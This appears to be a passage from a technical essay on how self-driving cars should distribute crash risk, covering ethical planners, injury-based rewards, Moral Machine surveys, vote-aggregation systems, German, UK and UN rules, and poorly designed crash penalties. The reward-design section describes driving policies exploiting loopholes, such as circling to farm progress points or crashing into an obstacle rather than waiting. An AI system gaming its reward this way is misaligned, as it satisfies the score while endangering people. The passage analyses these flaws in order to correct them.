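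The table also includes a version in which the cyclist will probably ride out of the way, so swerving has only a 30% chance of hitting him.

| Manoeuvre | Average risk per person | Average difference in risk | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and hit the pedestrian | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| Swerve left, certain to hit the cyclist | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Swerve left, 30% chance of hitting the cyclist | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.25 |
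| Swerve right and hit the wall | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.06 |

If swerving left is certain to hit the cyclist, least total risk favours braking, because a 0.10 probability of injury to one person is a lower total than 0.06 to each of two. Equality and maximin both favour the wall, which spreads a smaller risk over two people. If the cyclist will probably ride clear, least total risk and equality both favour swerving left. Maximin still favours the wall because it does not count the 70% chance that nobody gets hurt.

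Adding the three columns with equal weights and γ = 1 favours the wall in both versions. Maximin has the most influence despite the equal weights, because the numbers in the last column are mostly larger. Raising γ reduces that influence. In the version with the 30% chance, the wall is still narrowly favoured at γ = 3, but at γ = 4 the car swerves towards the cyclist, so this seemingly technical setting can decide whom the car endangers.

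### Who gained in the simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to the car's passengers, and a standard planner, which didn't account for risk. The simulated road users couldn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle.

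Nearly all the risks were close to zero, so the researchers concentrated on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that accounted for risk made everybody safer than the standard planner did. The ethical planner left the car's passengers at a similar risk to the selfish one, but clearly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. If this holds on real roads, carmakers could protect people outside the car with little added risk to their customers.

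The evidence from simulated crashes is weaker. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The researchers attribute this partly to inaccurate risk estimates and partly to the small number of crashes. The crashes are still the more independent test, because a planner that minimises calculated risk would be expected to lower it.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a planner should also consider how well others can predict the car. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may know the gap is safe, but the other driver doesn't. Their planner calculates the risk from the car's perspective and from everyone else's. It can minimise the risk as the car sees it (egoistic), the risk as others see it (altruistic) or the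 average of the two (collective).

The planner was tested in 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a US motorway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result, because it put the car at much more risk than the collective setting did without consistently making others much safer. In one merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider one when they couldn't.

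The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers also didn't react. Surprising a driver is dangerous mainly because of what the driver might do next, so these tests leave out much of what the method is meant to improve.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that Geisslinger's planner doesn't account for a crash being worse for one party than for the other. That seems mistaken, because the planner's injury model calculates each party's harm separately from mass and protection. Their other criticism, that the planner considers only the car's own uncertainty about what will happen, is fair.

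### Learning from injuries instead of collisions

A reinforcement-learning policy can minimise expected harm without calculating a collision probability. If engineers deduct the harm, H, from the reward after each simulated crash, a manoeuvre that crashes in 30% of attempts loses 0.3 × H on average, which is its risk. This method directly rewards minimising total risk. Equality of risk is harder to turn into a reward, because two people can face the same risk before a crash that injures only one of them.

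Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained two policies to steer and brake in the last 0.25 to 1.5 seconds before a crash. In the CARLA simulator, the policies received small images in which every pixel carried a label such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". One network compressed each image into 128 numbers, another predicted the next set of numbers, and a third chose the steering and braking. The first policy lost one point for each person involved in a collision. The second lost points according to how badly people were likely to be hurt, using

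1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

for each pedestrian hit at v km/h, and (Δv/71)⁴ for each car occupant, with Δv in miles per hour. Both formulas come from crash research and estimate the risk of death. The formula for pedestrians is based on 2,127 people hit in Germany between 1999 and 2007.

In the worked example, these formulas give a risk of about 0.9% for the pedestrian at 24 km/h and 2.3% for the cyclist, if he is treated as a pedestrian. Each passenger faces a risk of about 0.9% if the car hits the wall. With two passengers, braking is the best option. With one, braking and hitting the wall are almost tied. An empty driverless taxi should always hit the wall. So under this reward, the number of people in the car can determine whether it hits someone outside.

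The researchers compared both policies with a car that braked in a straight line. The table gives the average estimated risk to pedestrians when the danger appeared half a second before impact.

| Policy | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 0.89% | 5.40% | 6.08% |
| Trained on the number of people hit | 0.17% | 2.46% | 2.86% |
| Trained on injury | 0.05% | 1.09% | 3.49% |

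Both learned policies did much better than braking alone. Training on injury worked best at the two lower speeds, but at 30 m/s the simpler reward protected pedestrians better. The paper gives no margins of error, so this reversal could be due to chance. The averages must include many runs in which the car didn't hit a pedestrian, because full braking from 30 m/s with half a second left still means an impact at almost 90 km/h, for which the formula gives a risk of about 74%. With 1.5 seconds left, all three policies reduced the risk to pedestrians to zero, so the choice of reward mattered only in the most sudden emergencies.

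In these simulations, the other road users couldn't do anything to avoid the crash. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) studies vehicles that exchange information by radio. Three vehicles follow one another closely, and the first brakes as hard as it can. If the second does the same, the third may run into it, but if the second brakes more gently, it may hit the first. The researchers trained a policy for the middle vehicle to minimise harm to all three.

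They measure the harm to each vehicle by the square of the closing speed, multiplied by the other vehicle's share of their combined mass. The two shares add up to one, so the total harm in a collision is the squared closing speed. Two collisions at 3 m/s therefore count as less harm (18) than one at 5 m/s (25), and a policy trained with this measure may accept an extra crash to make the worst one milder.

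The final system combines the learned policy with an older method that calculates the best constant braking force. When the first vehicle brakes, the system predicts how much harm each would cause and uses the one that would cause less. Wang and colleagues tested it in 10,000 random scenarios using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Braking by the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
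|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant force | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Combined system, SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Combined system, PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The combined system caused 83% less harm than maximum braking. Most of that reduction came from considering the vehicle behind at all, since the older method, which also did so, had already cut harm by 71%. Learning then removed a little over 40% of the remaining harm. In one scenario, the PPO policy accelerated briefly before braking hard, which gave the vehicle behind more room.

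Another test shows that counting crashes can favor a policy that does more harm. The researchers stopped training one policy early and used it without the older method. It crashed in 75% of scenarios, compared with 85% for the best constant force, but its average harm was higher, at 12.2 compared with 9.9.

These vehicles were travelling at about 20 m/s with gaps of only 5 to 10 metres, which they would cover in a quarter to half a second. A safe following distance would prevent most such situations. The middle vehicle also had information on how hard the others could brake, and there were no pedestrians. The results are most relevant to lorries that deliberately drive close together.

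### The cyclist with the helmet

Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, and only one wears a helmet. If the harm would be 0.20 with the helmet and 0.30 without it, minimising total risk means hitting the cyclist who took the precaution. Equality and maximin lead to the same choice, because it also makes the difference in risk and the greatest harm smaller. Changing the weights on the three principles therefore can't solve this problem.

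Supporters of weighing harm can leave helmets out of the injury model. Geisslinger's model distinguishes only between people inside and outside vehicles, so it assigns the same harm to cyclists with and without helmets at the same speed. Porav and Newman's policies couldn't detect helmets either, because their images labelled every part of a person alike. But leaving helmets out means accepting more expected injuries for the sake of fairness, which conflicts with minimising harm. The exclusion is also harder to enforce when a network learns from full camera images and detailed injury data, because it might learn that helmets predict milder injuries.

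The effect on people's incentives is probably small, because a helmet helps in every fall and crash, while a car would very rarely have to choose between two cyclists. The choice would still be unfair to the cyclist whom the car hits.

The same reasoning shifts risk from pedestrians and cyclists to people in cars, since a car body protects its occupants much better than a helmet protects a cyclist. Few people object to this, perhaps because drivers bring most of the danger to the road. If so, who caused the risk matters as well as who can best survive it.

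### Who created the danger?

The pedestrian in the worked example stepped into the road, while the cyclist was simply riding along. Many people would think it wrong to hit the cyclist to spare the pedestrian, even if that reduced the total harm. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that the distribution of risk must take into account how responsible each person is for creating it. There is also a practical risk that, if cars always protect whoever is in front of them, some pedestrians will learn to walk out and rely on the cars to stop.

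Under Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility principle, a person's responsibility depends on whether they broke a traffic rule, how much danger their type of vehicle brings to the road, and what options they had. To check for a broken rule, the planner calculates everywhere a person could legally and physically go. If a collision would happen outside that area, the person may be responsible for it. Drivers also bear a small share of responsibility however well they drive, because their vehicles are heavy.

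If the pedestrian's share is 0.5, the average risk for braking falls from 0.025 to 0.0125. In the version where the cyclist will probably ride clear, minimising total risk then means braking instead of swerving towards him. Unlike a rulebook that ranks fault first, this approach lets a large enough difference in harm outweigh a difference in responsibility.

However, a car can't reliably judge responsibility in a fraction of a second. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a careless pedestrian and one running from an attacker look the same to the planner. Geisslinger also describes a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle that the self-driving car can't see, and who appears to be at fault despite reacting correctly. A child who runs out from behind a van breaks a rule too, yet few people would want her injury to count for less.

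The researchers did not settle how much responsibility each kind of violation should carry, and they never tested the principle. For now, it would be safer to apply the principle only where responsibility clearly differs, such as between a driver on the wrong side of the road and a person on the pavement.

### Do the principles belong together?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal as the planner. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the criticism, the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. For example, Rawls proposed maximin for the basic institutions of a society, as an alternative to maximising total welfare. The planner applies it to a single manoeuvre and adds it to a term that minimises total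 risk.

In his dissertation, Geisslinger defends the mixture by arguing that each principle leads to bad decisions when used alone. Minimising total risk can put all the danger on one person. Equalising risk can mean choosing a high but equal risk for two people over low but slightly different risks. He also considered choosing at random between trajectories, which some regard as the fairest method, but rejected it because the car might carry out a manoeuvre it had already rated as worse.

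This is a good argument against relying on one principle, but it doesn't justify any particular mixture. When the principles conflict, the choice depends on how they are weighted, and none of the theories behind them provides the weights. Geisslinger tried to derive them from a survey of nine questions about how to divide risk between people. Respondents disagreed most about whether to reduce the total risk or protect the worst-off person, which determines whether the car should brake or hit the wall in the first version of the worked example. He averaged their answers but calls the result a compromise, not a consensus, and notes that the respondents weren't representative.

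The critics have since written a book about how to regulate such dilemmas. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) quotes the book's message that "we the people have to decide" whom cars should save.

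## The case for letting public judgement and law set the objective

A manufacturer that weighs a pedestrian's injury against a passenger's is deciding for someone who never bought its car and may not know the weights exist. Societies usually settle such questions in public. Parliaments set speed limits, and courts decide who pays after a crash. Engineers can estimate what a swerve would do, but that doesn't give them a mandate to decide who should bear the risk.

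Most people make allowances for a driver who swerves on reflex, because the driver is making one choice under pressure. Engineers choose calmly, months ahead, for every car in a fleet, so their choice is more like a regulation. There is also a practical reason to involve the public. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue in *The Moral Machine Experiment* that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to use the cars.

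### The trolley and the tunnel

In the trolley problem, most people say they would divert the tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Far fewer say they would push a man off a bridge to stop it, although this also kills one person to save five. People seem to care about how a death comes about as well as how many die.

The philosopher Jason Millar adapted the puzzle for self-driving cars in 2014. In his tunnel problem, you are riding on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of a tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the entrance and kill you. Millar asked what the car should do and who should decide. In a reader poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, 64% wanted the car to continue and kill the child. On who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% chose lawmakers, and only 12% chose the designer or manufacturer. The readers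 volunteered, so the poll is weak evidence about the wider public.

### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors judge such dilemmas. In each one, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups of one to five members, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. Each session has 13 dilemmas, which vary nine factors, such as the number of victims, their age, and whether they are crossing legally.

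In 2018, Awad and colleagues published their analysis of the 39.61 million decisions they had collected from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, they calculated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features of the scenes. The difference for age was 0.49, so visitors choosing between young and old characters spared the young about three-quarters of the time.

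Visitors showed the strongest preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had a moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally and a weak one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. They also tended to favour women, fit people and people of higher social status. Among the roughly 490,000 visitors who filled in a survey about themselves, none of these preferences reversed with age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

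Countries differed more. The researchers compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three broad clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young was much weaker there.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had stronger preferences for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

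People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that followed local opinion might therefore have to protect a jaywalker less in those countries than in others.

The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. They also judged cases in which someone was certain to die, while an actual car faces uncertain injuries. Even in the worst version of the worked example, probably nobody would die, whether the car hit the pedestrian, the cyclist or the wall. We can't tell from the visitors' answers about who should die how many broken legs people would accept to avoid a small chance of a death.

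### Cars for other people

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked whether people would ride in the cars they approve of, a question missing from the Moral Machine. They surveyed about 1,900 US residents across six online surveys. The study appeared in *Science* in 2016.

In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

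Participants were much less willing to buy such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them to minimise deaths was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protects its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people would like others to have cars that minimise deaths but would prefer to ride in protective ones themselves.

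Governments often solve such problems by making everybody follow the same rule, but on average participants disapproved of a law that would enforce the sacrifice, even when it saved ten people. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore increase deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often.

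That argument depends on stated intentions in 2015 predicting what people buy. The researchers said that opinion might change, and their participants weren't a representative sample. Driverless taxis also weaken the argument, since a passenger may think less about the car's crash policy than someone buying a family car.

### From votes to a score

Researchers have already turned Moral Machine answers into software. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors. The system works in four steps:

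1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a list of weights, w, that describes that voter's preferences.
3. Average the weights of all voters.
4. In an emergency, score each available outcome with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

An outcome is a list of numbers, x, recording who would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Its score is w·x, meaning that the software multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The model assumes that the probability of a voter preferring outcome x to outcome z is

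P(x preferred to z) = Φ(w·x − w·z),

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the scores are the same. Suppose a voter's weights are −1 for each death and a further −0.3 if the victim is crossing legally. Killing two passengers scores −2, and killing one lawful pedestrian scores −1.3. The difference is 0.7, so the model predicts that this voter would choose to kill the pedestrian about 76% of the time. The learning step adjusts the weights until they make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible.

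Because the weights are averaged in advance, the car does not have to consult a million models in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, in their model, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties under all the common voting rules, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

With two options, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests, and with ten options in 95.1%. Averaging therefore loses little information, but this agreement doesn't measure how accurate the individual models are. In simulations with artificial voters, 30 comparisons per voter were enough to pick the right winner 84.3% of the time, but the Moral Machine supplied only about 14 per voter. The researchers acknowledge that the data includes contentious features such as gender and profession, and leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm.

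The system chooses an action during the emergency. Developers could use the votes in training by deducting points for a simulated crash according to the averaged score, or by using the score to label which of two trajectories is better.

But averaging weights can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows this with two groups, each made up of people with identical preferences. It represents each group's weights as an arrow and calculates how often, when the groups disagree, the average of everyone's arrows gives the outcome the minority prefers. This happens less often as the angle between the two groups' arrows grows. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes when the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart.

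People can also vote strategically. The majority can exaggerate its position so that the average exactly matches what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups settle into fixed strategies that neither wants to change. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the victim's fate would depend on a lottery. Feffer and colleagues also want disadvantaged groups to have a real say through discussion, which a better formula can't provide.

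### Training on comparisons

Developers can train a driving policy on comparisons without first working out a score. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts with a policy already trained by imitation and a collection of paired trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. Yang and colleagues give the loss for each pair as

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w | o) / π_ref(y_w | o)) − log(π(y_l | o) / π_ref(y_l | o))]),

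where o is what the car observes, y_w the preferred trajectory and y_l the rejected one. π is the policy in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparisons affect the policy.

The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one. At the start, the two policies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose people prefer braking in lane to swerving towards the cyclist. If training doubles the probability of braking and halves that of swerving, the bracket rises to 1.39 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

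Comparisons suit unavoidable collisions in one respect, because people can say which of two bad outcomes is less bad without putting a number on either. But the loss doesn't account for how much worse the rejected trajectory is, so a pair in which one trajectory is slightly less comfortable counts the same as a pair in which one kills somebody.

In published driving research, the comparisons rarely come from the public. Yang and colleagues describe several systems:

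| System | Who or what supplies the preference |
|---|---|
| DriveDPO | similarity to human driving, combined with a rule-based safety score |
| VL-DPO | a vision-language model that compares simulated drives |
| TakeAD | experts who take over from the policy |
| Drive My Way | an individual's driving habits and instructions |
| DriveCritic | people who compare pairs of trajectories, whose answers train a model to judge others |

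DriveCritic comes closest to asking the general public, but comparing driving styles is very different from voting on who should bear a risk. In DriveDPO and VL-DPO, engineers still set the objective through their choice of rules or model. Yang and colleagues also warn that a policy learns little from pairs of trajectories that don't expose a meaningful trade-off. To learn a public preference about unavoidable collisions, it would need pairs in which both trajectories hurt someone.

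### Rules that already exist

Legislatures have a stronger claim to speak for the public than a website does. Their members answer to voters, and courts can protect minorities from them.

Germany acted first, when its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel appointed by the transport minister, published 20 rules in 2017. Under rule 7, protecting people takes priority over protecting animals or property. According to rule 8, engineers can't fully standardise genuine dilemmas between one life and another. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, and any offsetting of victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

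The commission's rules were not binding, but Germany wrote part of them into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, at first in defined areas. A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, backed an amended version with votes from the CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP.

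Section 1e of the Act requires such vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The number of people isn't a personal characteristic, so the section seems to allow the system to take it into account. It is less clear whether a cyclist's helmet counts as a personal characteristic.

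Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The Act sets this general standard but doesn't specify whom a car should hit in an emergency. It may have more effect on how the car drives beforehand, because a careful driver might have passed the parked van at less than 50 km/h.

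UN Regulation No. 157, from 2021, is more specific about the manoeuvre. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it applies to the worked example only by analogy. When a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary and may also steer to avoid it. But in the original version, the car could not cross its lane markings while steering to avoid the collision. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so the 1.8-metre swerve would have broken the rule even if the next lane was empty.

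| Text | Swerve into an empty lane | Brake and hit the pedestrian | Swerve into the cyclist | Swerve into the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | open | open | ruled out if he counts as uninvolved | open |
| Section 1e, German Road Traffic Act | favoured if it prevents injury | open | open, but hard to square with reducing harm | open |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | open | open | open, but hard to call careful | open |
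| UN Regulation No. 157, original version | ruled out | open | ruled out | ruled out |

The German commission's rule about uninvolved people is hard to apply. It could mean that the car should hit the wall to spare the pedestrian, because only the passengers chose to travel in a heavy machine. But the pedestrian stepped into the road, and a car that brakes as hard as it can isn't obviously sacrificing anyone.

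Both the UK and UN rules were still developing in 2026. The British government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Regulators need the safety principles before they can assess cars against them. The UN's vehicle forum aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026. These dates are official targets and don't show what is now in force.

### Quick answers and considered judgement

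Someone who clicks through 13 dilemmas in a few minutes may give different answers after reading about braking distances or talking to a cyclist who has survived a crash. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys because they might not adequately reflect the real situation. People are also more willing to approve of a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to buy one, which suggests that their answers depend on whether they imagine themselves on the pavement or in the car.

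Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of the noise cancels out when software averages many voters. Averaging cancels random mistakes but not a bias that most voters share, such as the one created by scenarios in which someone always dies. More convincingly, they also cite a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff acted as the voters. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A panel of citizens could do something similar for cars after hearing evidence and discussing it.

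There is also some evidence that people's actions match their survey answers. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual-reality car and confronted them with collisions. Participants generally spared the greater number, consistent with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. But they knew nobody would be hurt, so the experiment can't show what they would do on a real road.

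### When the majority prefers what the law forbids

The preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German ban on weighing personal characteristics. Awad and colleagues warn that lawmakers would have to explain the ban and would face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed children, but they don't conclude that lawmakers should give way to the public's preference.

The legal objection is about more than age, and von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, connects it to human dignity and the equal worth of all people. If the law permits algorithms to make life-and-death choices, people could take this as approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others. Support from a large majority wouldn't remove that concern, because the principle of equal worth is meant to protect people whom the majority values less.

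Defenders of voting can accept this and give the law priority. Noothigattu and colleagues designed their system to hold a vote only when the car can't avoid the dilemma and legal constraints don't determine what to do. Developers could also remove age, sex and status from the outcomes before anyone votes. This would respect the ban while letting the public decide, for example, how to weigh one pedestrian against two passengers.

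*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that such a system substitutes survey data for moral facts. A car could match public opinion perfectly and still act wrongly. This is a good objection to treating agreement with a survey as proof of ethical behaviour. It has less force against the argument about mandate, which doesn't require the public to be right. Even a bad speed limit chosen by voters has an authority that a manufacturer's private choice would lack.

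But this authority comes from a fair procedure, and volunteers on a website don't provide one. An elected parliament or a randomly selected citizens' panel would have a better claim to decide what existing law leaves open. Either could also consider less dramatic questions than whom to hit, such as how slowly a car should pass a row of parked vans and how much delay everyone should accept as a result.

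## What should a crash cost in the training signal?

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. For the nine with enough detail, it compared the score for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with the score for a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions.

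One of the seven is the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017. It gave one point for each metre of progress and, by Knox and colleagues' estimate, deducted only about two for a crash. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway scored 501 points, while a parked car scored none. Another of the seven came from a racing game, where crashing matters less.

The other two reward functions scored parking higher but still set a very low standard. Under the stricter one, driving scored higher than parking as long as the car went at least about one kilometre between crashes. Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States, and a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would still score higher than parking under the stricter reward.

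### Rewarding guesses about good driving

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, which means they rewarded behaviour expected of a good driver as well as outcomes such as arriving or crashing. Some gave the car points for staying near the lane centre, steering straight or overtaking, and one deducted points for changing lanes. These guesses about good driving are usually right, and they help a policy learn when arrivals and crashes are too rare to teach it much. But in an emergency, changing lanes may be the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

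Shaping can also create loopholes, where a policy raises its score through behaviour that nobody wanted. In the classic case, a car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. A more dangerous loophole appears when a stationary obstacle blocks the road. One reward in the survey deducted one point per second and ten points for a collision, so waiting for more than ten seconds would lose more points than driving into the obstacle.

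Engineers can close the first loophole by rewarding only changes in a quantity such as the remaining distance to the destination. A car that drives in a circle then loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Such methods can guarantee that shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the papers that used shaped rewards, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

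Later reviews suggest that practice has changed little. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most papers still added up the terms for safety, progress and comfort, and that many deducted the same amount for every collision. They found only one method for checking a reward function, which Knox and colleagues had proposed. In Delavari and colleagues' 2025 review of CARLA research, the most common terms included collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre, which is a form of shaping.

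Neither review repeated the comparison between crashing and parking, so we don't know how many newer rewards would fail it. At least one recent reward is still lenient. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave 10 points for reaching the destination and deducted 5 for a collision, so one completed trip made up for two crashes, even without the points for progress. The system also used a separate optimiser to enforce safety constraints, so it didn't rely on the reward alone.

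### How many kilometres per crash?

Knox and colleagues' calculation finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for an outcome and p is the share of trips that succeed. The distance per crash at this point is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash.

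Suppose a completed trip of one kilometre earns 10 points, parking earns 0, and a crash halfway earns −95 (5 for progress minus a penalty of 100). If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking earn the same on average when 10p = 95(1 − p), so p / (1 − p) = 9.5. That is 9.5 completed trips per crash, or one crash per 10 kilometres when the half kilometre driven before the crash is included.

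When parking earns nothing and every kilometre earns the same, the calculation becomes very simple:

kilometres per crash = crash penalty / reward per kilometre.

People tend to underestimate how large the penalty for a crash has to be. If a network earns one point for every ten metres driven and loses a thousand for a collision, it breaks even at one crash per 10 kilometres. Moving the break-even point to one crash per 800,000 kilometres, which is much closer to what human drivers achieve, would require a penalty of about 80 million points.

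A policy trained with a low crash penalty won't necessarily crash often, because it still gets more reward by avoiding a crash when doing so has no downside. The size of the penalty matters when safety requires a tradeoff, such as waiting a few seconds behind a cyclist.

### Why a huge penalty can stop the car

At the start of training, a policy drives badly. If it crashes on one trip in ten and the penalty for a crash is 8 million, its average score is about −800,000 per trip, while standing still scores 0. Training therefore teaches it to stand still. That is the right choice for such a bad driver, but a car that never moves gets no driving experience and can't improve.

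Researchers often avoid this by penalising slow driving. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, warn that giving speed too little weight can leave the car stationary. They chose their weights by trial and error. Their reward deducts 20 points for a collision and, at each step, half the square of the difference between the car's speed and the desired speed. If speeds are in metres per second, driving 23 km/h below the desired speed for one step loses about as many points as a collision. Other researchers end a simulated drive when the car has stood still for too long.

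Knox and colleagues propose keeping the true penalty and using a lower one only as a temporary aid. Engineers would first work out the true penalty from the crash rate they are willing to accept. They would start training with a much smaller penalty and raise it as the policy improved. If driving earns 10 points per kilometre, a policy that crashes every 10 kilometres still scores higher by driving than by parking as long as the penalty is under 100. Once the policy can drive 1,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty can rise to almost 10,000. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, which engineers could train by imitation learning.

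They didn't test the gradual method, which is limited in practice because a good policy rarely crashes. Even Gigaflow, which simulates 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour, would produce only about nine crashes an hour from a policy that crashed once every 800,000 kilometres. Simulators that draw camera images are much slower.

Group-relative training (GRPO) limits the effect of a large crash penalty because it divides each advantage by the spread of scores within the group. If three of four sampled trajectories score 10 and the fourth crashes, the crash gets an advantage of −1.73 whether it scored −95 or −8 million. Suppose that driving fast scores slightly better than driving slowly in 99,999 scenes and causes a crash in one, and that the policy's inputs don't show in advance which scene is dangerous. Each scene has a similar influence on training, so the policy learns to drive fast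 however large the penalty is. Engineers can leave out the division, but then a single crash may outweigh everything else in a batch.

### When every option scores zero

In the worst version of the worked example, where every option ends in a collision, NAVSIM's score can't tell the options apart.

*iPad* (2025), which uses the score in training, sets the collision term to 0 if the car is moving when it hits a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, and to 0.5 if it hits a fixed object. The drivable-area term is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road. *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that the score multiplies these terms, so a 0 in any one of them makes the total 0.

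| Manoeuvre | Collision term | Drivable-area term | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed and hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brake and hit the pedestrian at 24 km/h | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve left and hit the cyclist at 35 km/h | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve right and hit the wall at 35 km/h | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The group's average score is zero, so every advantage is zero. Only GRPO's penalty for changing the policy remains, so the car keeps whatever response it had before. If it learned from startled drivers to brake too late, training on this scene won't correct that. The score also can't reward braking that makes a crash milder, because its collision term can only be 0, ½ or 1 (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026).

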